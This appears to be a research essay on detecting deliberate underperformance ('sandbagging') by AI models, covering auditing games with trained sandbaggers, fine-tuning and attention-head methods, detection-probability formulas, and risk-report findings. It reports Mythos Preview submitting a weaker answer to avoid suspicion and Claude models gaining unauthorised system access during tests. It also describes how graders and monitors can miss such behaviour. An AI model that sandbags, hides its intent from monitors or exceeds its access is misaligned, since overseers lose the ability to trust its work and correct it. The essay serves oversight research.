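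The blue team did better in an earlier trial, catching one of the two sandbaggers without accusing any innocent model. But the sandbaggers in that trial were cruder, and the innocent models had no quirks. Real models have plenty of quirks, so the later, harder game is probably a better guide to how well detection would work on them.

Training was the most effective method. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task correctly, which restored Cedar's full performance. This also worked on Oak, but the researchers discovered that only after the game because the blue team had run out of time. Training on other kinds of task did not restore Oak's performance, so an analyst would need an example of the task on which the model was underperforming.

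The size of an improvement can also overstate how much a model was concealing. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking puzzles after training, although the trigger showed that it had been concealing only 13. Baobab, which was concealing nothing, gained 10 points on science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, but warn that it is less reliable for identifying it.

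A provider could apply the method to a group of disappointing real conversations. An expert would correct one reply, the provider would train a copy of the model on the corrected reply, and the copy would answer the other requests in the group. Doing the same with a matched group of ordinary requests would show how much such training usually helps.

### Models that underperform on their own initiative

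The red team decided when Cedar and Oak would underperform and trained them to do it. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) calls this developer-induced sandbagging. In model-initiated sandbagging, the model underperforms because of its own learned aims.

A model that underperforms on its own initiative might be easier to catch than Cedar and Oak, because it may have to reason about when to underperform, which they did not need to do. But it might also recognise an attempt to bring out its abilities and resist. Taylor and colleagues caution that their success with a single demonstration may not carry over to such a model, since a trained trigger may be easier to remove than a goal. Their tests also had clear right answers, unlike much of the work in usage logs.

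Niyigaba and colleagues' method has a related problem. They compared a model's internal activity when it was answering honestly and when it was underperforming. They then switched off some of the attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose activity had changed most. This recovered some of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy in the honest state by at most 1.25 points. To choose those heads, however, they needed examples of the model in both states, and an analyst with a suspicious log doesn't know which examples are honest.

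Niyigaba and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models deliberately underperformed without being told to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and mislabelling data. Researchers constructed these scenarios, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in real work.

### Whether real traffic makes detection easier

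The best argument for using logs is that real requests seldom look like tests, as OpenAI's replay experiments showed. A model that withholds an ability only during tests might therefore use it in ordinary work, and the logs would then show better performance than the test results predicted. This also has innocent explanations, since users may supply helpful background or better tools, or the test may have marked correct answers wrong.

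Anthropic has run into this problem with tests that ask a model to do an ordinary job while secretly completing a second task. Mythos Preview can probably tell that these are tests, and a model with something to hide might deliberately fail them to seem harmless. Anthropic suggests training a hidden goal into a copy of the model, then measuring how well the copy hides that goal during realistic work, without a suspicious prompt.

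Logs also give a sandbagging model many chances to expose itself. If *r* is the chance that a single sandbagged session reveals the intent and someone notices, the chance of at least one discovery in *n* such sessions is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* at 0.5%, a model that sandbags in 1,000 sessions has a 99% chance of being caught, but one that sandbags in only 20 has about a 10% chance. The formula also assumes that each session is an independent chance for the model to reveal its intent, whereas a model that hides its intent well may hide it every time.

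Anthropic makes a similar argument about what it calls diffuse sandbagging of safety research, in which a model writes slightly buggy code, pursues unpromising ideas or spends needlessly long on experiments. Each act could pass for an ordinary mistake. But the model would have to underperform often to do serious damage, and Anthropic expects its researchers would notice because they pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work.

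That argument is fairly convincing for code that the researchers can test. It is less convincing when a model proposes hypotheses or interprets results, where Anthropic expects monitoring to be less effective. A researcher who gets a mediocre idea doesn't know what better idea the model could have offered. Anthropic's assurance would also still allow large slowdowns. For projects that are a staff member's main priority, Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely to "more than quadruple" the time needed to implement an experiment correctly.

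Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect outside the company. A small firm that uses a model for specialised biology may produce only a few dozen comparable sessions, and it may be using the model because it has no expert of its own.

### What risk reports have found

The closest thing to a documented case comes from a test of Mythos Preview. The model had several answers to an AI research task, all with unfairly good scores, and deliberately submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. This meets the definition of sandbagging, since the model did worse than it could have for a purpose. But it seems to have been hiding an unfair advantage rather than real skill, and it did so in an evaluation, not in real-world use.

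Anthropic had checked for sandbagging systematically by having another Claude model grade 1,000 test transcripts for signs such as refusal and deliberate inaccuracy, according to *Sandbagging*, a summary of its methods. The final Mythos Preview produced 403 of the transcripts, and a version made to refuse less produced the other 597, which were on biology. Apart from the one transcript, Anthropic considered the results reassuring. It was "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its tests of the model's ability to act covertly, though it had been more confident about earlier models. The auditing games showed that a grader may find nothing suspicious in a sandbagger's transcripts.

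In one test, a model had to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate, an ability that could help it misbehave too rarely for anyone to notice. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6, which looked suspicious because Mythos Preview is generally much more capable. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that all the models tended to doubt themselves when their chosen method called for the action, but Opus 4.6 overcame the doubt more often. Anthropic thinks this explains the difference, but doesn't completely rule out sandbagging.

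Part of Anthropic's argument is that Mythos Preview probably couldn't fake such a plausible weakness without revealing the pretence in its written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that this is somewhat circular, because evidence that a model is bad at hiding things comes partly from tests that a model with something to hide would want to fail. It puts more trust in tests such as mathematics problems, where the model has no obvious reason to do badly.

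Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) repeats the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and lists the possibility that this is wrong as a limitation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi agrees that conscious sandbagging would probably come to light over time, but thinks that models also do worse on some work because they lack motivation, which would be harder to catch. Searching for stated intentions would miss this underperformance. Comparing matched tasks could reveal it, but couldn't distinguish it from deliberate sandbagging.

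In October METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

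Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not search the logs themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR reports that its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review.

### How much the lack of confirmed cases shows

The lack of a confirmed case is informative only to the extent that someone would have found and published one. Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that some model sandbags in ordinary use, and *d* the chance that such a case would have become public. If none has, the probability falls to

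*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 20%, finding no cases lowers it to about 2% when *d* is 90%, but only to about 18% when *d* is 10%.

*d* is probably high for crude, frequent sandbagging, since many users and researchers would run into it, but it may be very low for rare sandbagging on specialised work. Outsiders have also had little opportunity to look for sandbagging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered only one month.

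A company can search its own records for misbehaviour and still miss a case, as Anthropic did when looking for something other than deliberate underperformance. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR.

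Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but the method depended on the incidents leaving addresses that software could look for, and a needlessly poor research idea leaves no such trace.

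Anthropic also takes some reassurance from its earlier models, because it would expect to have seen warning signs by now if they had been consistently pursuing harmful aims. It accepts that a model could in principle act only in ways that go unnoticed for many months after release, but thinks this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, which weren't good enough at hiding things to avoid giving some sign. It gives the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger advance than previous releases. This evidence makes frequent sandbagging by the older models unlikely, but rare sandbagging by the newest ones is still hard to rule out.

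A provider could roughly estimate *d* by mixing sessions from models like Cedar and Oak into its internal logs, without telling the analysts which ones, and counting how many they find. It should also include sessions from models that have odd habits but don't deliberately underperform, to measure false alarms. If analysts found only a tenth of the planted sessions, a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that no model was deliberately underperforming.
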